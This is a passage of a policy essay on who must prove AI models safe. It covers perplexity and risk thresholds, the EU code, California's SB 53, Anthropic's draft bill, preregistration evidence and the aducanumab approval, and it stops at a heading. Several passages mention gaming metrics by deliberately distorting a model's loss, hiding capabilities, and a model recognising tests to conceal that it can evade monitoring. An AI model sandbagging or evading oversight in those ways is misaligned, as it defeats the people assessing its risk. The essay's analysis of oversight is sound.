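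OpenAI's own figures support this objection. According to Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have let through nearly everything OpenAI built until late 2025. (The company changed how it divides text into tokens in between, which may distort the comparison.)

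Companies' models are also hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. David Manheim, who co-wrote the classification of Goodhart's law, points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their average losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

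Deliberate gaming is harder to fix. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model assigns Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity becomes infinite at the first Z in the test text, although it may be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that at once but could more easily miss a milder version. If a company trained its model to assign an extremely low probability to a token that appears once in every thousand, adding 100 to the loss each time, the average loss would rise by 0.1. A true loss of 0.60 would then be measured as 0.70.

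Larsen and his colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and to retrain models briefly to bring out abilities that a company has hidden. They add that what counts as gaming may be unclear, for instance if a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at once. They still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because perplexity is concrete. That is a good reason to use it as the trigger, but it doesn't help whoever then has to judge the safety case.

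Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining alone could lead companies to shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

He would track three more things alongside loss: overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Capability scores depend on benchmarks that saturate, a model that recognises a test may hide its ability to evade monitoring, and METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up varied widely with the method. The three measures are still worth adding if they fail in different cases.

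Suppose perplexity fails to trigger a review for 30 percent of dangerous models, and the review lets through 5 percent of the dangerous models it covers. In total, 33.5 percent get through. Even a perfect review would reduce this only to 30 percent, because the models that the trigger missed would never be reviewed. But if a second measure also misses 30 percent, independently of the first, and either one can trigger a review, only 9 percent of dangerous models go unreviewed and 13.6 percent get through. Using both measures also means reviewing more safe models, but this is much less of a burden than stopping them.

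Anthropic has its own interest in where a limit is set. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's data include an unreleased November model with a much lower loss than its predecessors, so a tight limit could soon restrict Anthropic. This interest doesn't weaken his comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3.

A limit may also become harder to keep the longer it lasts. Larsen and colleagues expect companies to go on finding better training methods that they aren't yet allowed to use in their largest models. A company that broke the rule, or a thief who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly. The longer a developer waits, the more it gains from passing the review, so whoever judges the safeguards will come under increasing pressure to approve them. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, and they would prefer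 that it also limit training methods.

### Tolerated harm as a threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, make a stronger case for numeric thresholds than one based on perplexity. They distinguish capability thresholds, which describe what a model may be able to do before it becomes too dangerous, from *risk thresholds*, which state directly how much risk is too much. In their example, an AI system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

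If society accepts a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of an attack costing $10 billion, it accepts $10 million a year in expected extra damage. With such a figure, a company can compare safeguards by how much expected damage each prevents per dollar, and a regulator can compare two companies' models, or compare AI with dams and aircraft. They can't make these comparisons if one company promises "a strong argument" and another promises "adequate safeguards".

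A risk threshold also hardly goes out of date. One defined by a $10 billion attack will still make sense after benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified have been forgotten.

The risk is hard to estimate. Aircraft engineers can count component failures over millions of flights, but nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused with AI. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk thresholds are harder to evaluate reliably than capability thresholds. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and, for now, base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. If risk estimates become more reliable, they think risk thresholds should play a more direct part. They also regard regulators, not companies, as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

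This compromise brings back tests that can become obsolete, but it gives a company a standard for replacing them. The new test has to correspond to the same tolerated harm as the old one, so a company that quietly loosened its threshold would have to explain why the harm had become more acceptable.

Unreliable estimates also make the burden of proof more important than the threshold itself. Suppose the law tolerates a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a certain catastrophe, and honest experts put the chance for a new model anywhere between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred. Nobody can prove from these estimates whether the risk is above or below the threshold, so the model is held back if the developer has to prove that the risk is below it, but released if the government has to prove that the risk is above it.

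### Europe and California

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) puts the burden of proof on the developer. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold.

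Under the code, a developer defines which levels of risk it considers acceptable, assesses its model against them, and adds a safety margin for possible errors in the assessment. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must then justify the decision in a report to the EU's AI Office, including the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Outside evaluators must normally take part, with exceptions, for example if the developer can't find qualified ones.

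If the evidence is inconclusive, a developer that follows the code should not go ahead. But the developer makes that judgement first, using criteria it wrote itself, and doesn't need permission to release the model. The AI Office usually gets the report only around the time of release. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and demand that they restrict or withdraw a model. Oversight therefore depends heavily on whether the AI Office has enough skilled staff to tell a weak justification from a strong one.

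California requires much less proof. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. They must tell the state about serious safety incidents. The developer decides whether to release a model, and no official can block it under this law. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer may still release the model unless its own framework forbids it.

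To penalize a developer under SB 53, California's attorney general has to prove in court that the developer broke its own framework or another duty under the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is little for a company with billions in revenue. Making a company's own promises enforceable also gives it a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is safer for it than a precise one.

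SB 53 reverses the burden of proof in whistleblower cases. If an employee responsible for addressing safety risks shows that protected whistleblowing probably contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. This matters because officials will often learn about omitted evidence only from an employee.

The law's definition of a frontier model already looks dated. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that per training run, and many used far less. These include models that advanced the frontier. The duties attached to frontier models may not apply to them unless later training brings them over the threshold. Perplexity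 would be a better trigger because it falls when methods improve, even if computing doesn't increase.

### Anthropic's draft bill

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Anthropic used similar figures in a draft federal bill it circulated in Congress, which Politico revealed on 16 October 2026. The figures in SB 53 help determine which risks a developer has to assess and disclose, whereas those in the draft help determine when the government may stop a model.

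According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on that scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's control. Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge.

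| Rule | Who decides | Evidence required | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Not settled | Adequate safeguards at each limit | Developers wait |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, with the Commission able to intervene | A justification that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | The developer should not proceed |
| SB 53 | The developer | Its own framework and a published report | The developer may proceed unless its framework forbids it |
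| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the government's request | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk | The model stays available |

Anthropic's decision to switch on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 shows how much the last row matters. The company acted on inconclusive evidence, and a government with the same evidence would almost certainly have lost in court under the draft.

Neely, an adviser on technology governance, expects the bill's effect to depend on its details, especially the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent". A model that helps someone make a weapon over the next eighteen months may be very dangerous, but not imminently so. It is also unclear how likely the catastrophe has to be. If a model has a 1 percent chance of killing 10,000 people, the expected toll is 100 deaths. A judge who was certain of those odds but read "risk" as "more likely than not" would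 still have to allow the model's release.

The government would get much of its evidence from independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. They would assess developers periodically and report any imminent risk of the listed kinds within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, but a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. An evaluator who concluded that a model's safety could not be determined would not have to report this within 72 hours, because that deadline applies only to imminent risks.

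*Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that the draft would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting. These laws produce evidence, though they don't stop models. A federal law that requires more proof from the government while removing some of its sources of evidence could leave the government worse off, unless the evaluators supply the missing evidence.

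### The critics and Anthropic's reply

The main rival in Congress to Anthropic's draft bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers Anthropic's draft much weaker than that act. He argues that the draft puts the company's business interests ahead of its safety concerns and could forestall stronger rules later. He thinks it would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today if courts took the bill's high bar as a sign that Congress didn't want the government to intervene on weaker grounds.

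Other safety advocates were just as critical, and one complaint was that evaluators would not need a licence (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc, 2026). Licensing would make it harder to set up a compliant evaluator, but it would not by itself change who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A bill can be stricter than Anthropic's in many ways and still require the government to prove danger. So ranking the two bills doesn't show whether the FRONTIER Act would have held back a model on the evidence available in May 2025.

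Anthropic replied that the draft contained "sensible policies" that it had been advocating since June. Stanciuc reports that the company also called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. This concession may preserve some of the evidence from state reporting, but it doesn't change who bears the burden of proof.

There is a reasonable case for putting the burden of proof on the government. Neely gives Anthropic some credit because a test that a court can enforce is far more useful than voluntary principles. An official who could block any model on suspicion alone might hold back useful ones or punish a company for political reasons. Courts usually ask the government to justify an emergency order, and the power to issue one can exist alongside ordinary checks that put the burden on the developer.

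The draft is weak because it seems to offer the brake without those checks. Congress could add a short hold, say thirty days, that a judge may order when the government shows serious grounds for doubt. During the hold, the developer would have to produce its evidence and answer an independent evaluator. The hold would continue if the developer failed to show that the risk was acceptable. The developer of a safe model would lose a month of sales, and the government would not have to prove an imminent catastrophe with evidence that only the developer has.

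## How much selective reporting preregistration prevents in medicine and psychology

A developer that has to prove its model is safe can choose which results to submit, and medical researchers can do the same. A trial of a heart drug may record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and a dozen other outcomes. If the drug fails on the most important one, it may succeed on another by chance, and the researchers can report that one instead. Preregistration is meant to prevent this by fixing the measures and the analysis in advance. *Outcome switching* means reporting different outcomes from those named in advance without saying so.

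Estimates of how well preregistration works range from a very large effect to none, partly because the word covers anything from a few lines in a public database to a detailed plan that a journal has reviewed and accepted.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

The most dramatic figures come from trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main result a trial sets out to measure. Of the 25 published later, 2 (8 percent) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

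The fall is almost as steep as the one from 65 to 10 percent in the example of the ten tests. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. Without registration, the researchers could have presented that outcome as the main one and claimed success in 12 to 14 of the trials, or 48 to 56 percent, which is close to the old rate. This comparison is within the same trials, so it doesn't depend on medicine having stayed the same for forty years.

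Other things also changed around 2000, though. Ordinary heart care improved, which left new treatments less room to help. NHLBI also became directly involved in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design can't show what caused the fall. They did rule out the explanation that later trials compared drugs with stronger rivals, because about 60 percent of trials in both periods used a placebo.

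The fall is just as steep among the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's tables that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. This counts against another possible explanation, that the earlier trials measured easier things. Many of the earlier trials tested whether a drug lowered blood pressure or widened an artery, while most later ones counted events such as deaths and heart attacks.

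The timing of registration is a more serious weakness. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry, so their researchers can't have registered them before starting. They may still have registered them before seeing any results, but Kaplan and Irvin recorded only whether registration came before publication.

The 8 percent at NHLBI is low even for very large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 such trials (28 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Some of the fall at NHLBI may therefore reflect which treatments it chose to test. Registration probably explains a good part of the fall, but not all of it.

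### What happened to 58 correction letters

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested whether registration had ended outcome switching. The team compared published trials with their registered plans, covering all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline that lets researchers change their outcomes if they disclose and explain the change, so the team counted only undeclared changes.

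One study found differences between planned and reported outcomes in 58 of the 67 trials it checked. The trial researchers correctly reported 76 percent of their planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of their secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without saying that these were new. The study team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials.

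| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that any interested reader could compare an article with its registration and protocol. The team needed between one and seven hours to make that comparison for a single trial. *JAMA* wrote that inaccurate registrations were more a matter for the people who oversee the registries. Both journals said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although their articles also reported outcomes that had not been planned.

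*The Lancet* took five months on average to publish a letter, and its editors never said whether they thought the outcomes were correctly reported. The *Annals* editors warned readers not to rely on the team's assessments, and wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". The *BMJ* issued a formal correction to one trial, but no other journal corrected the outcomes of any of the 58 trials.

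The editors were right that a plan can be bad and that dropping a minor outcome may not affect a trial's conclusion. Those are reasons to allow changes to outcomes, as CONSORT does, but they don't justify hiding the changes. COMPare didn't test whether the changes made treatments look better, but Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which eight studies had examined this, and switching favoured significant results in half of the trials.

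The two sides also disputed the facts. The *New England Journal* gave journalists a list of six errors that the team had supposedly made about one trial. According to Goldacre and colleagues, all six objections were wrong, and in one the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after it. The team was assessing its own work, but anyone could check it because the team had published its coding of every outcome. It acknowledged two mistakes among 756 discrepancies.

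The journal that rejected letters most bluntly had the best record on primary outcomes, with 27 of 28 correctly reported. Its trials were also the most likely to have a public protocol from before the trial began. Five journals are too few to establish a pattern, but a journal's willingness to print corrections is evidently a poor guide to how carefully it checks papers before publication.

One trial had three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, one in each of two registries and one in a protocol. An AI developer could likewise record several plans and later cite the one that fits the results, unless the rules specify which plan counts.

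### Accepting a paper before the results exist

Some journals accept studies before the results are known. For these *Registered Reports*, reviewers assess the question and methods, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported that hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the Registered Reports.

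The 96 percent is suspicious by itself. A well-designed study might have a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect, so even if every hypothesis in psychology were true, honest researchers who published everything would confirm about 90 percent of them. The true rate should be much lower, because some hypotheses are false and many studies are too small. (Counting partly supported hypotheses as positive raises the figure somewhat.)

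It is harder to say how much of the gap is due to selective reporting. Suppose that researchers tested equally good hypotheses in both formats, so that 44 percent of all ordinary studies succeeded, and that journals published every success. The published success rate would then reach 96 percent only if journals published no more than about one in thirty of the failures. Selection could be that severe if researchers also turned failures into successes by trying other analyses, but a difference in the hypotheses probably contributes to the gap. People may choose a Registered Report when they doubt an idea or want to retest someone else's surprising finding. Scheel and colleagues therefore call reduced bias only a plausible factor.

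With Registered Reports, the journal accepts a study before the results are known, so a positive result doesn't help get it published. Ordinary preregistration leaves the incentive to report positive results in place, and the evidence that it lowers the share of positive results in psychology is mixed.

### Registration with and without a plan

Economists often register a trial without saying how they will analyse it. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, used this to distinguish registration alone from registration with a detailed analysis plan. They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Of these articles, 83 were on preregistered trials, 44 with an analysis plan and 39 without.

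Brodeur and colleagues looked for two kinds of bias. The first is *p-hacking*, in which researchers try several analyses and keep one that is statistically significant. If p-hacking is common, too many results will fall just past the significance threshold and too few just short of it. The second is publication bias, in which significant results are more likely to be published than non-significant ones.

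Registration alone made no visible difference to publication bias or p-hacking. A significant result was 1.67 times as likely to be published as an insignificant one if the trial was unregistered, and 1.65 times as likely if it was registered. Among registered trials, the ratio was 2.09 without an analysis plan and 1.38 with one. Results close to the usual 5 percent threshold were also about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant if the trial had a plan.

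This is weaker evidence for plans than it seems. Near the 5 percent threshold, trials with a plan did not differ significantly from unregistered trials. Much of the contrast arises because trials registered without a plan look worse than unregistered ones, and registering is very unlikely to have caused that. The three journals of the American Economic Association require registration, so some authors may do the minimum to comply. Brodeur and colleagues had not planned this part of their analysis in advance, and they label it exploratory.

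They also defined preregistration generously, counting any trial registered before it ended. Only 29 of the 83 would have qualified if registration had been required before the trial started.

About a third of the estimates in the registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration didn't mention. When the registration was vague, 74 percent of estimates matched a registered outcome, compared with 68 percent when it was specific. A researcher who registers "health outcomes" can report almost any health measure and still match the registration. An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its plan would have the same problem, because a vague plan is easier to follow than a specific one.

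Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit of plans might not last if journals made them compulsory, which they call a variant of Goodhart's law. They also mention an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys, which found that registration requirements in medical journals had not changed how results were distributed around the significance thresholds. That finding is another reason not to credit registration with all of the sharp fall in positive heart trials.

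### A paper on rigour that misdescribed its own preregistration

In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2024) reported that 86 percent of attempts to replicate a set of new findings succeeded, and they credited "rigour-enhancing" practices that included preregistration. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports that about half of the attempts to replicate findings from 164 older papers succeeded. One of Protzko's co-authors was the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration.

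*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024, after Bak-Coleman and Devezer challenged it. According to the journal's notice, quoted by Jessica (2024) in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, the authors had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the paper's title, although they reported that they had. They had also selected outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data.

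Jessica, a computer scientist, was a reviewer in the investigation. She had already criticised the paper on her blog, so she was not neutral, but the journal came to the same conclusion. The paper also reported that the pilot studies were preregistered, but when she looked for those preregistrations, she found only a handful.

The project's files were public, so anyone could have checked the paper's claims against them. Two reviewers complained before publication that the paper included too little about the pilot studies, but the journal published it anyway. The investigation alone took more than seven months. Jessica advises preregistering if it helps, but not expecting a few simple rituals to produce solid science.

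### Which part does the work

Nobody randomly assigned researchers to register their studies, write a plan or use the Registered Reports format, so in each comparison the researchers who worked under stricter rules may have differed from the others in other ways or tested different ideas.

These studies still suggest that preregistration works through a detailed plan, a check by someone else, and a consequence settled before the result is known. The evidence that detail helps comes mainly from economics and is modest. COMPare shows that without a reliable check, undeclared changes remain common even in journals that say they forbid them. Registered Reports have the largest effect, but they combine all three features, so we can't tell from the 52-point gap how much each contributes. Settling the consequence early probably matters most, because the other two make cheating harder but leave the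 reward for it in place.

AI companies can't fully copy this early decision. A journal can promise to publish a study whatever the result, but nobody should promise to release a model whatever its safety tests show. A company can commit in advance to publishing the results and to a rule for which results lead to which decision, but it will still want the model to pass. The effect of Registered Reports is therefore more likely to overstate than to understate what preregistration could do for graduation decisions.

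A drug company hopes to find an effect, while an AI developer testing whether its model helps people make weapons hopes to find none. Preregistration restrains researchers who search their data for a significant result, but it doesn't stop a developer from preregistering a study too small to detect an effect.

### A preregistered trial of AI help in the laboratory

The best example of a preregistered AI evaluation had this problem by accident. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus. Such a study measures *uplift*, the ability people gain from a model beyond what they could do with ordinary tools.

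The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work on five tasks. About half could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

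| Part of the trial | What the researchers did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Registered it | Before participants began |
| Random assignment | Registered the times at which they would draw public random numbers | Before the draw |
| Pipetting standard for moving on to later tasks | Added an easier one because few people passed | Day 2 |
| Required amount of DNA | Cut it from 5 micrograms to 1 | Before anyone submitted a sample |
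| Statistical analysis plan | Registered it | After the start, before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI |
| Required amount of virus | Cut it to a fifth | After the trial, also before they knew |
| Pooled estimate across all tasks | Added it and labelled it post hoc | After the results |

The change to the virus requirement looks the worst, because it affected the primary outcome and came after the trial was over. The researchers explain that they had supplied too little DNA for the original target. The blinding makes the change much less worrying, because researchers who made success easier couldn't know which group would benefit. Staff mixed the samples from both groups before testing them, and the two coordinators who knew the groups took no part in design, assessment or analysis.

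AI companies could use the same safeguard. If graders don't know whether an answer came from the old model or the new one, a company can fix a faulty test partway through without biasing the comparison.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). An author free to choose which result to emphasize could have picked a more alarming one. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, significantly more than the 63 percent of those without. People with AI also got further at 21 of 22 recorded steps. Hong and colleagues report all this, but their abstract puts the primary result first. This caution is justified because testing four separate tasks at the 5 percent level gives about a 19 percent chance of at least one false positive, if the tasks are independent.

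The null result is not very reassuring either. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of people to succeed without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It would have needed roughly 350 people in each group, instead of 76 or 77, to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

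The 95 percent confidence interval for the primary outcome runs from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. If a company had declared beforehand that only a fivefold increase would be dangerous, the trial would count as evidence of safety. If it had set the threshold at a doubling, the trial would be inconclusive, and the decision would depend on who bore the burden of proof. A preregistration must therefore state how much uplift is too much, as well as the outcome and the analysis.

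No release depended on the trial's result, because the companies had already released these models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 during the trial, the researchers could let participants use it from day 28 because they were testing access to the leading models rather than to one named model. This kept the trial current while it ran, but the paper came out almost six months after the last session. Its authors also caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

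Unlike a Registered Report, the trial had no guarantee of publication. An advisory board assessed the ethical risks and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, each had a representative on the board. There is no sign that they interfered, and the funders had no authority over the trial's design. But a board with this power could in principle suppress an unwelcome result.

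### How common preregistered AI evaluations are

Trials like this are rare. Hong and colleagues write that earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work had ten participants or fewer, were brief, or both. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on harmful uplift, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and criticizes small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. No one seems to have published a count of preregistered studies of this kind, but the number must be small because there are few such studies at all.

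Some studies use computer tasks instead of laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes one with eight benchmarks, 10 participants from non-technical backgrounds and 47 from technical ones. With so many measures and so few people, readers need to know which comparison the researchers had chosen as most important before they saw the results.

Vaccaro and colleagues call preregistration essential for uplift studies. A public plan could reveal dangerous methods, so they want government AI safety institutes to keep the plans in restricted archives and have independent experts review the methods before data collection. They also want studies large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. A researcher who finds no significant difference should have to show that any remaining effect is below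 a limit fixed in advance. That would stop a developer from passing off a small, inconclusive study as proof of safety.

Their proposal for the archives includes a detailed plan and an outside check, but no consequence. An institute could add one by asking the developer to record, along with the plan, which protections it will keep if the study can't rule out a dangerous uplift.

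## How the drug aducanumab was approved on a substitute measure

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until it shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works, normally with evidence from well-controlled trials. The outcome used to judge the drug in a trial, called the *endpoint*, depends on the disease. A heart drug may have to prevent deaths, and an Alzheimer's drug may have to slow memory loss.

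FDA's drug approval process is an evidence procedure that leaves the metric open, and it is older and much better enforced than any such procedure in AI. Even so, in June 2021 FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that none of the agency's 11 outside advisers had recommended.

### Agreeing on a trial in advance

A company can ask FDA to agree to the design of a trial, but only before the trial begins, through a process called special protocol assessment. According to FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), the agreement covers critical elements such as who may take part, the dose, the endpoints and the planned analysis. FDA aims to answer within 45 days.

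Once the trial is under way, the agreement can change only if FDA and the company both agree in writing, or if FDA withdraws because a "substantial scientific issue" essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness has emerged since the trial began. A newly discovered danger would qualify, as would evidence that the endpoint matters less to patients than previously thought. If it withdraws, FDA has to give its reasons in writing and offer the company a meeting.

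From 1997 to 2016, FDA's main drug centre made more than 1,000 of these agreements and rescinded fewer than 1 percent. One of those rescinded covered ANCHOR, a study by the drug company Amarin. The trade publication Pink Sheet reports that FDA no longer accepted lower levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, as a sign of lower cardiovascular risk.

An AI company could copy these conditions almost word for word for a test it has agreed with an outside reviewer. But the conditions mainly protect a drug company from a regulator that becomes stricter. If FDA and the drug company both want an easier test, they can agree on one, and patients have no say. The agreement also doesn't guarantee approval or settle which legal route to approval FDA will use, and FDA changed the route for aducanumab.

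### Two identical trials with different results

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid plaques, clumps of protein that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015 its maker, Biogen, began two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, which enrolled about 3,300 people in the early stages of the disease. The primary endpoint was a clinician's rating of memory, judgement, personal care and three other areas after 18 months. The scale runs to 18 points, and higher scores mean greater impairment.

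Biogen stopped both trials on 21 March 2019 because an interim analysis had predicted that they would fail. The analysis used a numeric threshold, which a change in the trials had undermined. People with a gene variant that raises the risk of brain swelling had at first received a lower dose. A later amendment allowed them the full dose, but one of the trials, ENGAGE, was further along by then, so fewer of its participants with the variant got a long course at the full dose. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* (Heidebrink and Paulson, 2024) explains that the interim analysis still assumed the drug would work about equally well in both trials, and steadily over time.

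Researchers had kept collecting data until the trials stopped. In October 2019 Biogen announced that it would apply for approval after all, based on a new analysis of the larger dataset. In EMERGE, people on the high dose had worsened by 1.35 points and people on placebo by 1.74, which is a 22 percent slower decline on the drug. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 1 percent of the time. In ENGAGE, people on the high dose did slightly worse than people on placebo.

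The two results are hard to reconcile. If the drug's true effect in both trials were exactly what EMERGE measured, an equally precise second trial would have only about a 0.5 percent chance of finding no benefit. So either the trials differed in some way that affected their results, or EMERGE overestimated the effect.

FDA staff disagreed about which it was, according to minutes in the House committees' document collection *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022). The clinical reviewers blamed the dose. Among people who had received more than eight uninterrupted full doses, the benefit looked similar in both trials, although the results for people with fewer full doses still conflicted. The statisticians replied that in EMERGE, the low dose had done better than the high dose after the amendment. People without the gene variant had also generally benefited less, despite receiving more of the drug. The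 statisticians' argument is stronger, because an explanation based on dose should at least hold within the successful trial. A third trial could have settled the matter, and RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* reports that the FDA statistician Tristan Massie called for one.

### Four votes in November 2020

On 6 November 2020, the FDA asked its advisory committee on nervous system drugs to review the evidence. NeurologyLive's *Aducanumab Approval Not Recommended by FDA Advisory Committee* and Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* report the votes.

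| Question to the committee | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is EMERGE, viewed on its own, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does PRIME, a small earlier trial, support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Taking everything together, can EMERGE serve as the primary evidence that it works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

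The advisers reached this verdict from a briefing document that favoured approval. FDA and the drug company usually write separate briefing documents, but FDA and Biogen wrote this one together. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, found that FDA's statisticians first saw the draft two or three days before their comments were due. FDA also asked Biogen to move an FDA-written paragraph into Biogen's section. An internal FDA review later concluded that a joint document was inappropriate when FDA's offices disagreed so much.

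The House investigators also counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between FDA and Biogen in the year before the application. At least 66 of them had no official record, and Biogen kept the minutes of the joint working meetings. According to HealthDay's *Congressional Report Slams FDA, Drugmaker Over Approval of Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm*, Biogen replied that FDA's review had found nothing inappropriate in the contacts before the application. A regulator can reasonably help a company make sense of a confusing dataset, but the office that had spent a year on this analysis then helped judge it. The statisticians who doubted the analysis were no longer invited to the working group from about October 2019.

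### A different route in three weeks

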